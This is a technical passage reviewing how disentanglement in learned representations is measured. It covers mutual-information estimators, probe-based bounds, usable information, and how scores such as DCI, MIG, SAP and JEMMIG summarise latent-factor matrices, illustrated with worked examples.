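The estimate depends on the number of bins. It is zero with a single bin and $\log_2 n$ when the bins are so narrow that each of the $n$ samples has its own, even if the latent and factor are unrelated. Carbonneau and colleagues describe the opposite, with maximal information for one bin and little for many narrow ones, but this contradicts the formula. Between these extremes, the number of bins can change which of two latents looks more informative.

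Let an object's position $v$ take the values 0 to 7 with equal probability, which makes three bits. Latent A merges neighbouring positions into four pairs and stores them as evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. Latent B distinguishes all eight positions but stores them on a doubling scale, as $2^{v-7}$, so its values run from 1/128 through 1/64 and so on up to 1. Dividing the range from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width gives:

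| Number of bins | Latent A (bits) | Latent B (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.55 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 2.41 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

Latent B determines the position exactly, but with five bins its five smallest values share the first bin, and A has higher mutual information with the position. With 20 bins, B has the higher value. The table uses exact probabilities, so it has no sampling error.

Carbonneau and colleagues demonstrated the effect on complete representations. Each latent was an increasing function of one factor between 0 and 1, with no noise and no mixing:

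$$z=1000^{\,0.25-\alpha}\tan\!\big(\omega(v-0.5)\big)+0.5,\qquad \omega=2\arctan\!\big(1000^{\,\alpha-0.25}/2\big).$$

At $\alpha=0$ the function is nearly straight. At $\alpha=1$ it is nearly flat in the middle and very steep at both ends. Every such representation is perfectly disentangled, complete and informative, so every score should stay at its maximum, but most of the scores computed from mutual information fell. With equal-width bins, most samples land in the bins near the middle of the range. This lowers the entropy of the binned latent, which limits how much mutual information it can have with the factor.

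With ten bins each for latent and factor, the formula gives a drop in estimated information from about 3.3 bits to 1.1 at $\alpha=1$, because the two middle bins of the latent then hold 97% of the samples. The true mutual information does not change, since the map is still invertible. Random forests did well in the same test, as expected, because their trees use only the order of a latent's values. The lasso also gave accurate disentanglement and completeness scores, although its prediction error rose as the map became less linear.

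Joshi and colleagues found the same pattern with a different set of curves. They passed each factor through its own invertible function, such as a cube or a hyperbolic tangent, and mixed the result with the untransformed factor in varying proportions. The measures based on mutual information performed poorly on these latents, while DCI disentanglement and a score based on rank correlation remained quite stable. MIG fell short of 1 even when each latent was a rescaled copy of one of several independent factors. Rescaling adds no curvature, so part of the shortfall must come from something else in the estimation.

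Choosing bins that each hold the same number of samples is a simple way to keep the estimate unchanged when an increasing map is applied to the latent, because these bins depend only on the order of the values. They don't help with a latent that is exactly zero on most inputs, because no choice of boundaries can split the tied values.

### Using the encoder's own noise

A variational autoencoder offers a way round bins. Its encoder turns an image $x$ into a probability distribution $q(z_i\mid x)$ for each latent, usually a bell curve with its own mean and width, and the model draws the latent from that distribution. Chen and colleagues use these known distributions in place of counts. If all $n$ images are equally likely and $n_v$ of them share the factor value $v$, their estimator amounts to

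$$I(z_i;v_j)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{\frac{1}{n_v}\sum_{s:\,v_j^{(s)}=v}q(z_i\mid x^{(s)})}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}q(z_i\mid x^{(s)})}\right].$$

To compute the mutual information, one picks an image, notes its factor value $v$ and draws a latent value from the image's distribution. One then divides the average density of that latent value over all images with the same $v$ by its average density over all images. The mutual information is the logarithm of this ratio, averaged over many draws. Chen and colleagues applied this method to two sets of rendered images. One set, dSprites, shows simple flat shapes with 6 sizes, 40 rotations and 32 positions along each axis.

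The method requires a list of the images that share each factor value, so it suits rendered images with discrete factors. Do and Tran (2019), in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, object that one can rarely specify how real images arise from a factor, and that a continuous factor has no such lists. They start from the images instead, and take the factor's value from each image's label. They also bring bins back in a gentler form. They divide the range from −4 to 4 into equal bins for every latent, and each image contributes to a bin the share of its bell curve that lies there:

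$$Q(a)=\frac1n\sum_{s=1}^{n}\int_{a}q(z_i\mid x^{(s)})\,dz_i.$$

An image with a wide curve is therefore spread over many bins and does little to distinguish factor values. On dSprites, with 100 bins, MIG computed this way was almost the same as with Chen and colleagues' estimator.

Much of the code in use bins only the mean of the encoder's curve. Suppose the encoder gives a latent the mean 0.01 for objects on the left and 0.03 for objects on the right, both with a standard deviation of 1. The sampled latent carries less than a ten-thousandth of a bit about the side. But the means distinguish the sides perfectly, so the estimate is a full bit if the bins are fitted to each latent's own range. Do and Tran criticise the library of Locatello and colleagues for using means and for fitting the bins to each latent's range. In their comparison, the library usually overestimated MIG for β-VAEs with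 a large β, which they suggest is because those models have wide curves.

They call this theoretically incorrect, and they are right about the sampled latent. But someone who uses the encoder afterwards may well feed the means to another model, and the means do reveal the side of the object. The choice between means and samples should depend on which the later model will receive, and the probe should use the same one if the two kinds of matrix are to be compared.

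Do and Tran also varied the number of bins on dSprites. MIG was low with few bins and levelled off above about 200 bins, but it ranked their models in the same order throughout. This suggests that the number of bins matters little when comparing similar autoencoders. The reversal of latents A and B is consistent with this result, because A and B are noiseless and have very different scales. In the autoencoders, the bell curves blur fine detail and training pulls all latents towards a common range.

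### Nearest neighbours

Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004), in *Estimating Mutual Information*, replaced fixed bins with neighbourhoods that adapt to the data. Plot every sample as a point with coordinates $z$ and $v$. For each point $s$, find the distance $\epsilon_s$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, where the distance between two points is the larger of their differences in $z$ and in $v$. Then count the points whose $z$ lies closer than $\epsilon_s$, whatever their $v$, and call the number $n_z(s)$. Do the same for $v$ to get $n_v(s)$. The estimate is

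$$\hat I=\psi(k)+\psi(n)-\frac1n\sum_{s=1}^{n}\big[\psi(n_z(s)+1)+\psi(n_v(s)+1)\big],$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large arguments. The result is in nats, and dividing by $\ln 2$ converts it to bits.

If the latent and the factor are unrelated, points that are close in $z$ are scattered in $v$, so many points are close in one variable but not the other. The counts are then large and the estimate is near zero. If the two are closely related, nearly all points that are close in $z$ are also close in $v$, so the counts stay near $k$ and the estimate is high. The neighbourhoods shrink where data are dense and widen where they are sparse, so there is no bin width to choose, although $k$ must still be chosen.

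Distances have no natural meaning for a discrete factor such as shape. Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, measures distance in the latent only. For each sample, one finds the $k$-th nearest neighbour among the $N_s$ samples with the same factor value, and counts the number $m_s$ of samples of any value within that distance:

$$\hat I=\psi(n)+\psi(k)-\frac1n\sum_{s=1}^{n}\big[\psi(N_s)+\psi(m_s)\big].$$

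As a check, suppose a factor has two equally common values and the latent's values for one are far from its values for the other. All the neighbours then share the sample's factor value, so $m_s=k$, and $N_s=n/2$. The estimate becomes $\psi(n)-\psi(n/2)$, which is very nearly $\ln 2$, or one bit.

### Neural estimators

Mutual information also measures how far real pairs of latent and factor differ from pairs matched at random. Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, train a network $T(z,v)$ to give high values to real pairs and low values to shuffled ones. In nats,

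$$I(z;v)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[T(z,v)\big]-\ln\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{T(z,v)}\big],$$

and a sufficiently flexible network could make the two sides equal. In practice both averages come from finite samples. McAllester and Stratos (2020) proved, in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, that no method can guarantee with high confidence a lower bound much above $\ln n$ from $n$ samples without assumptions about the distribution.

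Networks are most useful when the variables have many dimensions, where binning and nearest-neighbour methods fail. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, examined how such estimators depend on sample size, training time and network design. They concluded that estimates can be reliable even with few samples if a few dimensions describe the data accurately, and they proposed checks for detecting failed estimates. One latent and one factor make only two dimensions, so using a network for the entries of a latent-factor matrix adds training choices for little gain. Networks become attractive for whole blocks of latents.

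### When the true value is infinite

If the factor is continuous and the latent records it without noise, the true mutual information is infinite, because a real number has infinitely many digits and a perfect copy reveals all of them. This is a problem for all these estimators, and more data does not solve it.

Bins show how the infinity arises. If $\Delta$ is the bin width and $h(z)$ is the differential entropy of the latent, the integral counterpart of entropy for a continuous variable, then for small $\Delta$

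$$H(z\text{ in bins})\approx h(z)-\log_2\Delta.$$

Each halving of the width adds one bit. With a noisy encoder, the entropy that remains once the factor is known grows by the same amount, so the two increases cancel and the mutual information settles, as Do and Tran derive. Without noise nothing remains to cancel the growth. For a factor spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a latent equal to it, the estimators give these values:

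| Estimate for a perfect copy | Bits |
|---|---|
| 10 bins each | 3.3 |
| 100 bins each | 6.6 |
| Latent with added noise, standard deviation 0.01 | 4.6 |
| Latent with added noise, standard deviation 0.001 | 7.9 |
| Nearest neighbours, $k=3$, 1,000 samples | 8.6 |
| Nearest neighbours, $k=3$, 10,000 samples | 12.0 |

The latent is the same in every row. The figures reflect the bin width, the noise or the number of samples.

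Infinite mutual information also doesn't distinguish good latents from poor ones. A latent that follows an object's position exactly along the last tenth of its path, and is constant everywhere else, has infinite mutual information with position, even though a probe could recover almost nothing from it about the position of most objects. The difference appears only at a finite resolution. With 100 bins for each variable, this latent has 0.7 bits of mutual information with position, compared with 6.6 for the perfect copy.

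Discrete factors keep the value finite but have a similar problem. The dSprites images comprise 737,280 combinations of shape, size, rotation and position. If a noiseless latent gives every image a different number, even if the differences are tiny, that number identifies the image and hence all its factors. Each such latent would carry the full 2.58 bits about size and the full 5 bits about horizontal position. A matrix of true mutual information would then have identical rows, so it couldn't be used to tell which latent encodes which factor.

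In *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) tested a claim that networks first gain information about their inputs during training and later discard much of it. They traced the apparent loss largely to the activation function. Some networks use a function that flattens out at both ends, so as their weights grow, more values fall into the outermost bins and the estimated information drops. Networks with an activation that keeps rising for large inputs generally showed no such loss.

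Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that in a noiseless network with strictly increasing activations, the true mutual information between the input and a layer is generally either infinite or constant throughout training. They added noise inside the network, which makes the mutual information finite and dependent on the weights. Where it then fell during training, it fell because inputs of the same class clustered together. They argue that binned estimates in noiseless networks also track this clustering.

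For a noiseless latent, a binned estimate measures how well the latent separates factor values at a chosen resolution. This is often the useful quantity, since later models will not use extremely small differences in the latent. The resolution should be reported with the result, and it should be the same for all latents relative to their spread. Otherwise, the matrix will partly rank latents by scale.

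### A probe's loss as a bound on information

Regression and mutual information have a common footing when the probe outputs probabilities. Let $q(v\mid z)$ be the probability that a probe gives to factor value $v$ after seeing latent $z$, and let $L$ be its cross-entropy. Then

$$L=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(v\mid z)\big]=H(v\mid z)+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{p(v\mid z)}{q(v\mid z)}\right].$$

The last term is the average cost of using the probe's probabilities instead of the true ones, and it is never negative. The loss is therefore at least $H(v\mid z)$, which gives

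$$I(z;v)\ \ge\ H(v)-L.$$

If a factor has eight equally likely values and a probe predicts it from one latent with a loss of 1.2 bits on new data, the latent carries at least 1.8 bits about it. The loss must come from new data because a probe can reach a low loss on its training samples by memorising them. For a normally distributed factor with variance 1 and a probe with mean squared error $E$, the corresponding bound is $I(z;v)\ge\tfrac12\log_2(1/E)$. An error of 0.01 means the latent carries at least 3.3 bits about the factor.

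Binning fits the same scheme because the plug-in method is equivalent to a probe that looks up the latent's bin and predicts the factor's frequencies in that bin. The plug-in estimate is exactly the factor's estimated entropy minus this probe's loss on the samples used to fit it. A matrix of binned mutual information therefore uses one crude probe per latent-factor pair, scored on its own training data, whereas DCI uses one probe per factor with all the latents as input.

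However, lower bounds alone cannot show which of two latents carries more information about a factor. If a probe gives lower bounds of 1.8 bits for one latent and 1.2 bits for another, the second may still carry more information in a form that the probe failed to use.

### Information that a given probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn this weakness into a definition. Choose a family $\mathcal V$ of probes, such as all linear ones. Let $H_{\mathcal V}(v\mid z)$ be the lowest cross-entropy that any member of the family achieves when it sees the latent, and $H_{\mathcal V}(v)$ the lowest when it sees nothing. Usable information, or $\mathcal V$-information, is the difference:

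$$I_{\mathcal V}(z\to v)=H_{\mathcal V}(v)-H_{\mathcal V}(v\mid z).$$

If the family of probes is unrestricted, this measure equals ordinary mutual information. If the probes are linear and their predictions have normally distributed error of fixed variance, it is proportional to the share of variance explained. The notation uses an arrow because the measure is not symmetric, so predicting a factor from a latent may be easy even when predicting the latent from the factor is hard.

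For example, let a latent $z$ be spread evenly between −1 and 1, and let a factor record whether $z$ lies more than ½ away from zero. The latent determines the factor, so the mutual information is one bit. Now compare what different probes can use, from $z$ itself and from its magnitude $|z|$:

| Probe | Usable bits in $z$ | Usable bits in $\lvert z\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree with one threshold | 0.31 | 1 |
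| Decision tree with two thresholds | 1 | 1 |

A logistic regression extracts no usable information from $z$ because the factor is positive at both ends of the range. Replacing $z$ with $|z|$ raises the usable information for a one-threshold tree from 0.31 bits to 1 bit, but by the data-processing inequality it cannot raise the mutual information. Usable information can therefore increase when a model only rearranges what is already in its input, whereas mutual information cannot. Its disadvantages are that, unlike mutual information, it can be zero when the latent and factor are dependent, and it can change when an invertible function transforms the latent.

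*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason one might accept that drawback. It considers language models, whose latents are functions of a sentence. By the data-processing inequality, the latents cannot carry more information about a grammatical property than the sentence does. If the model gives different sentences different latents, they carry exactly as much, even if the model's weights are random. The most powerful probe available is the best choice for estimating mutual information, because it gives the tightest bound, but a perfect probe would only measure how much information the sentence itself carries about the property.

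The argument concerns all the latents together, and a single latent normally loses some information about the input. But the dSprites example shows that one noiseless latent can be enough to identify every input, so the argument can also apply to pairwise matrices. We usually want to know whether a trained model makes some property easy to read off, and measuring that requires specifying the kind of probe.

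### Loss-capacity curves

Eastwood and colleagues train a series of probes with increasing capacities $\kappa_1,\dots,\kappa_T$, such as random forests of increasing depth, instead of a single probe, and plot the loss on new data against capacity. The lowest point of the curve shows how much information is present, which is the informativeness of DCI. How quickly the loss reaches this minimum as capacity increases shows how easy the information is to extract, which they call explicitness.

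To score it, they take the area $A$ between the curve and a horizontal line at its lowest loss, up to the capacity where the curve first reaches that loss. With $\ell_b$ for the loss of a baseline guess and $\ell_*$ for the best possible loss, explicitness is

$$E=1-\frac{A}{\tfrac12(\kappa_T-\kappa_1)(\ell_b-\ell_*)}.$$

It equals 1 when the simplest probe does as well as any, and 0 when the loss falls linearly from the baseline to the best possible value over the whole range of capacities.

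For the latent $z$ above and trees of depth one to four, the loss is 0.69 bits at depth one and zero from depth two. The area is therefore 0.34, the denominator is 1.5, and explicitness is 0.77. The magnitude $|z|$ has the same informativeness but an explicitness of 1. With depths up to eight, $z$ would have scored 0.90, so explicitness is comparable only between representations tested over the same range of depths.

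Eastwood and colleagues compared several representations on about a million photographs of a robot arm with seven known factors. Three were artificial or untrained: the factors with a little noise added, linear mixtures of the factors, and the raw pixels. The table gives informativeness, on a scale where 1 is best, and explicitness, for neural-network probes and random forests:

| Representation | Informativeness, network | Informativeness, forest | Explicitness, network | Explicitness, forest |
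|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factors with noise | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Linear mixtures of factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Raw pixels | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| VAE | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| β-VAE | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The noisy factors are easy to use, but they have permanently lost some information. The linear mixtures retain all of it, and a linear probe can recover the factors directly, but a forest needs many splits to approximate a sloping boundary. Explicitness therefore depends on both the representation and the family of probes.

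Raw pixels were at least as informative as either autoencoder, as expected from the argument of Pimentel and colleagues. On a second dataset of rendered car images, a third type of probe scored higher with the VAE's latents (0.91) than with the pixels (0.87). Going from pixels to latents increased the information this probe could use, although it could not have increased the mutual information.

More oddly, raw pixels are also more explicit than the latents of either autoencoder. Eastwood and colleagues explain that a linear probe on thousands of pixels has far more parameters than one on ten latents, yet their scale treats both as having the lowest capacity. Autoencoders with more latents benefited in the same way, and their explicitness rose from 0.72 with ten latents to 0.93 with 500. How to measure a neural network's capacity is an open question, and the ranking of the raw pixels changed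 when Eastwood and colleagues used a linear scale for capacity instead of a logarithmic one. Forest depth is a more natural measure of capacity and does not depend on the number of inputs.

Explicitness is a perfect 1 even when a latent is pure noise, because no probe improves on the baseline, so the curve is flat and the area is zero. One should therefore interpret it only alongside informativeness.

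To show that explicitness is useful, Eastwood and colleagues trained 30 autoencoders and tested simple probes on 14 further tasks. Explicitness had a correlation of 0.96 with average performance for neural probes and 0.88 for forests. Disentanglement and completeness were much more weakly related to performance with neural probes. The high correlations are less surprising than they look, because the tasks were to predict weighted sums of the factors and whether each factor exceeded its median. If simple probes can read the factors from a representation, they will almost automatically do well on such tasks.

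## From a table of latents and factors to a single score

A published disentanglement score depends on how the matrix relating latents to factors is filled and how it is reduced to one number. *Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and Their Evaluation* (2020) describes DCI, MIG and two other scores in this way. The reduction typically uses the gap between the two largest entries of a row or column, but DCI uses entropies. If DCI and MIG disagree about a model, the cause may be the difference between feature importance and mutual information or the difference between entropies and gaps, and the two scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

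One way to find out is to apply several summaries to the same matrix. Take three latents (rows) and two factors (columns):

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.1\\0.1&0.1\\0.1&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

The first latent mostly encodes the first factor, the third mostly encodes the second, and the middle latent encodes a little of both. The entries could be importances or mutual information divided by each factor's entropy.

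### Entropies of rows and columns

DCI divides each row by its sum, treats the result as a probability distribution over factors, and measures how concentrated it is:

$$p_{ij}=\frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_{k}R_{ik}},\qquad D_i=1+\sum_{j=1}^{d}p_{ij}\log_d p_{ij}.$$

With the logarithm in base $d$, a latent related to a single factor scores 1 and a latent equally related to all of them scores 0. The overall disentanglement is a weighted average, in which each latent counts in proportion to its total importance:

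$$D=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\rho_i D_i,\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\sum_j R_{ij}}{\sum_{k,j}R_{kj}}.$$

In the example, the first row becomes (0.89, 0.11) and scores 0.50. The third row also scores 0.50, and the middle row scores 0 because its entries are equal. The weights are 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45, so $D$ is 0.45. A plain average would be lower, at 0.33, because the nearly useless middle latent would count as much as the others.

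Completeness does the same for columns:

$$q_{ij}=\frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_k R_{kj}},\qquad C_j=1+\sum_{i=1}^{m}q_{ij}\log_m q_{ij}.$$

Each column of the example scores 0.42. Carbonneau and colleagues average $C_j$ over the factors, while Joshi and colleagues weight each factor by its total importance. Both methods give 0.42 here because the columns have equal sums.

That is a low score for a factor with 80% of its importance in one latent. Entropy is sensitive to small entries, and the score also depends on the number of latents. Adding seven latents with no importance for either factor would raise completeness from 0.42 to 0.72, because the base of the logarithm rises from 3 to 10. Disentanglement would stay at 0.45, since the new latents have zero weight. Completeness is therefore hard to compare between models with different numbers of latents.

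### Gaps

MIG takes the two largest entries in each factor's column. If $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$ are the latents with the most and second most mutual information with $v_j$, then

$$\text{MIG}=\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{I(z_{(1)};v_j)-I(z_{(2)};v_j)}{H(v_j)}.$$

Chen and colleagues considered using only the largest entry, but gave two reasons for subtracting the second largest. First, if a model rotates the factors so that every latent is a mixture, several latents may each have a fair amount of information about the same factor, and the gap will be small. Second, if one latent already predicts a factor reliably, the other latents don't need to contain the same information.

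SAP (separated attribute predictability) applies the same gap to a different matrix. Carbonneau and colleagues describe each entry for a continuous factor as the share of variance $R^2$ explained by a linear regression on that one latent, and each entry for a categorical factor as the accuracy of a decision tree that sees only that latent. SAP is thus a regression score but, like MIG, a marginal one. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2019) applies SAP to two latents, each the fifteenth power of a different independent factor. The score is only 0.32, although each latent determines its factor exactly, because $R^2$ here measures only linear fit. With squared rank correlations instead, the matrix would contain only ones and zeros, and the same gap would be 1.

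MIG-sup, a later supplement to MIG, takes the gap along rows instead. It divides each mutual information by the factor's entropy, then, for each latent, subtracts the second-highest value from the highest. MIG-sup therefore measures disentanglement, whereas MIG measures completeness.

In the example, every column has a gap of 0.70. The rows have gaps of 0.70, 0 and 0.70, so MIG-sup is 0.47 if it averages over all three latents and 0.70 if it leaves out the middle one. MIG-sup is meant to average over only the "meaningful" latents, but Carbonneau and colleagues note that the paper proposing it does not explain how to choose them. They also see no objective threshold for choosing them, and suggest weights like those of DCI.

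A small gap can mean either that the latents carry little information about a factor or that several latents carry much of the same information. If one latent carries a tenth of a factor's entropy and no other latent carries any, the gap is 0.1, the same as for two latents carrying 0.9 and 0.8. Julka, Wang and Granitzer (2024), in *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations*, tested this with representations that they already knew to be disentangled or not. When each of two factors had its own latent, MIG was 0.99. When they removed some of the factors' categories from the representation, MIG fell to 0.45, while DCI's disentanglement and completeness scores stayed at 0.99. DCI measures this loss separately, with its informativeness score.

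### Other ways to summarise a row

The Modularity score of Ridgeway and Mozer, as Carbonneau and colleagues give it, compares each latent's other entries with its largest one, at factor $j^*$:

$$M_i=1-\frac{\sum_{j\ne j^*}I(z_i;v_j)^2}{(d-1)\,I(z_i;v_{j^*})^2}.$$

The score averages $M_i$ over all latents. Dividing each latent's entries by the largest one discards their overall size. With two factors, a latent that is only noise, with an estimated 0.002 bits of information about one factor and 0.001 about the other, scores 0.75. It has the same weight in the average as a latent that fully determines a factor.

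Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, propose InfoMEC, whose letters stand for modularity, explicitness and compactness. Write $N_{ij}=I(z_i;v_j)/H(v_j)$. The modularity part takes the share of a latent's row that belongs to its largest entry and rescales the average so that an even row scores 0:

$$\text{InfoM}=\frac{\frac1m\sum_{i}\frac{\max_j N_{ij}}{\sum_j N_{ij}}-\frac1d}{1-\frac1d}.$$

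InfoC applies the same calculation to columns, with $m$ and $d$ exchanged. InfoE measures the usable information (described in the previous section) that simple probes can extract about each factor from all the latents together, as a fraction of the factor's entropy.

Two further scores try to cover several properties in a single number. Sepliarskaia and colleagues proposed one that Carbonneau and colleagues call DCIMIG. For each latent, it takes the gap between the two largest entries of the row and credits the gap to the factor with the largest entry. Each factor keeps only the largest gap credited to it, or zero if it has none, and these gaps are added up and divided by the total entropy of the factors. The other is JEMMIG, from Do and Tran, which subtracts the gap from the joint entropy of a factor and its best latent:

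$$\text{JEMMIG}_j=H(v_j,z_{(1)})-I(v_j;z_{(1)})+I(v_j;z_{(2)}).$$

A lower JEMMIG is better. Its first two terms equal $H(v_j\mid z_{(1)})+H(z_{(1)}\mid v_j)$, which is the information about the factor that is missing from the latent plus the information in the latent that is unrelated to the factor. To get a score between 0 and 1, Carbonneau and colleagues divide JEMMIG by its maximum, $H(v_j)+\log B_z$ for a latent with $B_z$ bins, and subtract the result from 1. Unlike the other scores, JEMMIG can't be computed from the latent-factor matrix alone, because the matrix doesn't contain the joint entropy.

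The other summaries give the following results for the example, assuming each factor has an entropy of one bit where mutual information is required:

| Summary | What it compares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DCI disentanglement | entropy of each row, weighted | 0.45 |
| DCI completeness | entropy of each column | 0.42 |
| MIG or SAP | top two entries of each column | 0.70 |
| MIG-sup, all latents | top two entries of each row | 0.47 |
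| Modularity | other entries of each row against the largest | 0.66 |
| InfoM | largest share of each row | 0.52 |
| InfoC | largest share of each column | 0.70 |
| DCIMIG | best row gap for each factor | 0.70 |

Completeness, MIG and InfoC are all meant to measure whether each factor is carried by a single latent, yet they range from 0.42 to 0.70 on identical entries. The same representation could therefore have a completeness of 0.42 in one paper and a MIG of 0.70 in another.

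### How the choice of summary changes the ranking

Different scales would matter little if the summaries ranked representations in the same order, but they don't. Sepliarskaia and colleagues object to entropy with an example of eleven factors, in which each latent has an entry of 0.8 for its own factor and 0.02 for each of the other ten. DCI scores it 0.6. They argue that a latent which reflects one factor well and all the others equally poorly deserves a high score. Moving the remaining 0.2 around within the row shows how each summary treats it:

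| A latent's entries for eleven factors | Entropy | Gap | Largest share | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for one, 0.02 for each of the others | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 for one, 0.2 for another | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 for each of two | 0.71 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 for each of four | 0.42 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| The same for all eleven | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The latent with one sizeable second factor scores better on entropy, the latent with ten faint ones scores better on the gap, and the largest share is the same for both. Which latent is better depends on the use. Ten faint side effects may be preferable for changing one factor without visibly affecting another, while a single clear one may be preferable for making a short list of what each latent concerns. Faint entries may also be estimation error, which is a reason to avoid a summary that weighs them heavily.

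The gap works worst in the lower half of the table, where it is zero whether a latent encodes two factors or all of them. The same happens in a column, because the gap depends only on the two latents with the highest entries. Carbonneau and colleagues observed this when they gradually mixed each factor with its neighbour. Several scores reached zero once two factors had equal weight in a latent, just as they would if the latent mixed all the factors. DCI did not reach zero, because its entropy is highest only when all the entries are equal.

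Another example from Sepliarskaia and colleagues shows what follows from looking only at columns or only at rows. There are two factors of one bit each and three latents. Each factor has a latent of its own, which carries $a$ bits about it, and the remaining latent carries $b$ bits about both. Disentanglement is then $a/(a+b)$, MIG is $|a-b|$ and DCIMIG is $a$:

| $a$ | $b$ | Disentanglement | Completeness | MIG | DCIMIG |
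|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0 | 1 |

With $a=0$ and $b=1$, one latent carries both factors and the others carry nothing. MIG is perfect because each factor's information is in a single latent, even though both factors share it. In a simulation by Julka and colleagues, two factors stored in one latent similarly scored 0.82 on MIG and 0.88 on SAP. JEMMIG gives a lower score for $a=0$, $b=1$. Once one of the two bits is known, the latent still has one bit of entropy, so with four bins the rescaled score is 0.67.

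With $a=b=1$, DCIMIG gives a perfect score because it keeps only the best latent for each factor and ignores the latent that mixes the factors. Sepliarskaia and colleagues count this as a success for their score because they want to choose a good subset of latents. That makes sense for someone who can discard the other latents, but not for someone who has to use or control the whole representation. (Their published table gives a disentanglement of about 0 and a MIG of about 0.5 for this case, but their formulas give the reverse.)

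### Factors without latents, and latents without factors

A matrix can have an empty column because the model dropped a factor, or an empty row because the latent encodes something nobody measured. The weights determine how much each affects the score.

Joshi and colleagues prove that a model can omit factors without lowering its DCI scores for disentanglement and weighted completeness. Suppose the factors are independent, and the model copies some of them into one latent each and omits the others. With enough data, no latent has any importance for an omitted factor, so that factor's column in the table is all zeros. Disentanglement and weighted completeness then both approach 1, however few factors remain, and only informativeness falls.

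If we add a third factor to the example matrix and no latent encodes it, disentanglement rises from 0.45 to 0.65. This is because the score compares how mixed each row is with the maximum possible, and a row mixed between two factors is further from that maximum when there are three. MIG falls from 0.70 to 0.47 because it averages the gaps for all factors, and the new factor's gap is zero.

Joshi and colleagues describe their matching experiment inconsistently. In one place they report that DCI finds perfect disentanglement even when nine of ten factors are lost, and in another that its disentanglement score declines steadily as factors are dropped. A likely explanation is the scaling of the columns. The proof assumes that the importances for an omitted factor are close to zero, as lasso weights would be. But many implementations make each factor's importances sum to one, so an omitted factor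 keeps its full weight. If $m$ of $d$ factors remain and the importances for each omitted factor are spread evenly over the $m$ latents, disentanglement becomes

$$D=\frac{m}{d}\cdot\frac{\log m}{\log d}.$$

With ten factors, this gives a steady decline, from 0.86 when nine remain to 0.35 when five do. In the small example, the third factor would then lower disentanglement to 0.22 instead of raising it to 0.65. Neither figure is a good measure of how mixed the latents are. It is safer to report informativeness separately for every factor and compute disentanglement only over the factors that the latents predict.

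Carbonneau and colleagues tested the opposite case by copying eight independent factors into eight latents and then computing the measures with only some of the factors. The representation stayed the same, so the scores should have too. DCI, MIG, SAP, JEMMIG and DCIMIG passed this test. MIG-sup and Modularity did not, because they average over all latents, including those whose factor is missing from the matrix. With four of the eight factors included, MIG-sup averages four gaps of about 1 and four of about 0, giving about 0.5. Carbonneau and colleagues conclude that such measures are unsuited to real data, where one can rarely list every factor.

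Passing the test gives only limited reassurance, however, because each latent in it encodes exactly one factor. If a latent mixes a measured factor with an unmeasured one, its row has only one nonzero entry, and DCI scores it as perfectly disentangled. This could easily happen in practice. Chen and colleagues, for example, left shape out of their factors for dSprites and identity out of their factors for a set of rendered faces, treating both as noise. A latent that mixed size with shape would have looked like a pure size latent in any matrix built from their factors. JEMMIG would give some indication of the mixing, because the shape information increases $H(z_{(1)}\mid v_j)$, but harmless noise would increase it too.

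### Mutual information with DCI's entropies

If filling and summary are separate choices, one can also combine mutual information with DCI's entropies. Two papers have done so, for different reasons.

*An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022) studied image models with about 1,000 latents, where earlier work on disentanglement had used around ten. It argues that gaps are unfair to such models, because the more latents there are, the harder it is for one to stand out. Boosted trees have the opposite effect, since they give most latents no importance, which makes large representations look cleaner. They are also slow. For one model with 1,000 latents, computing DCI took more than 14 hours, compared with under 20 seconds for the proposed replacement, MED (mutual information based entropy disentanglement). MED fills the matrix with

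$$R_{ij}=\frac{I(z_i;v_j)}{\sum_k I(z_k;v_j)}$$

and then applies DCI's row entropies and weights unchanged.

Top-$k$ MED is a variant for models in which only some latents are disentangled. It assigns each latent to the factor for which it has the largest entry, keeps the $k$ latents with the highest $D_i$ for each factor, and recomputes MED on those. This can find a useful subset, but selecting latents by their score and then reporting that same score will inflate the result for a model with many latents to choose from, unless one computes the final score on new data.

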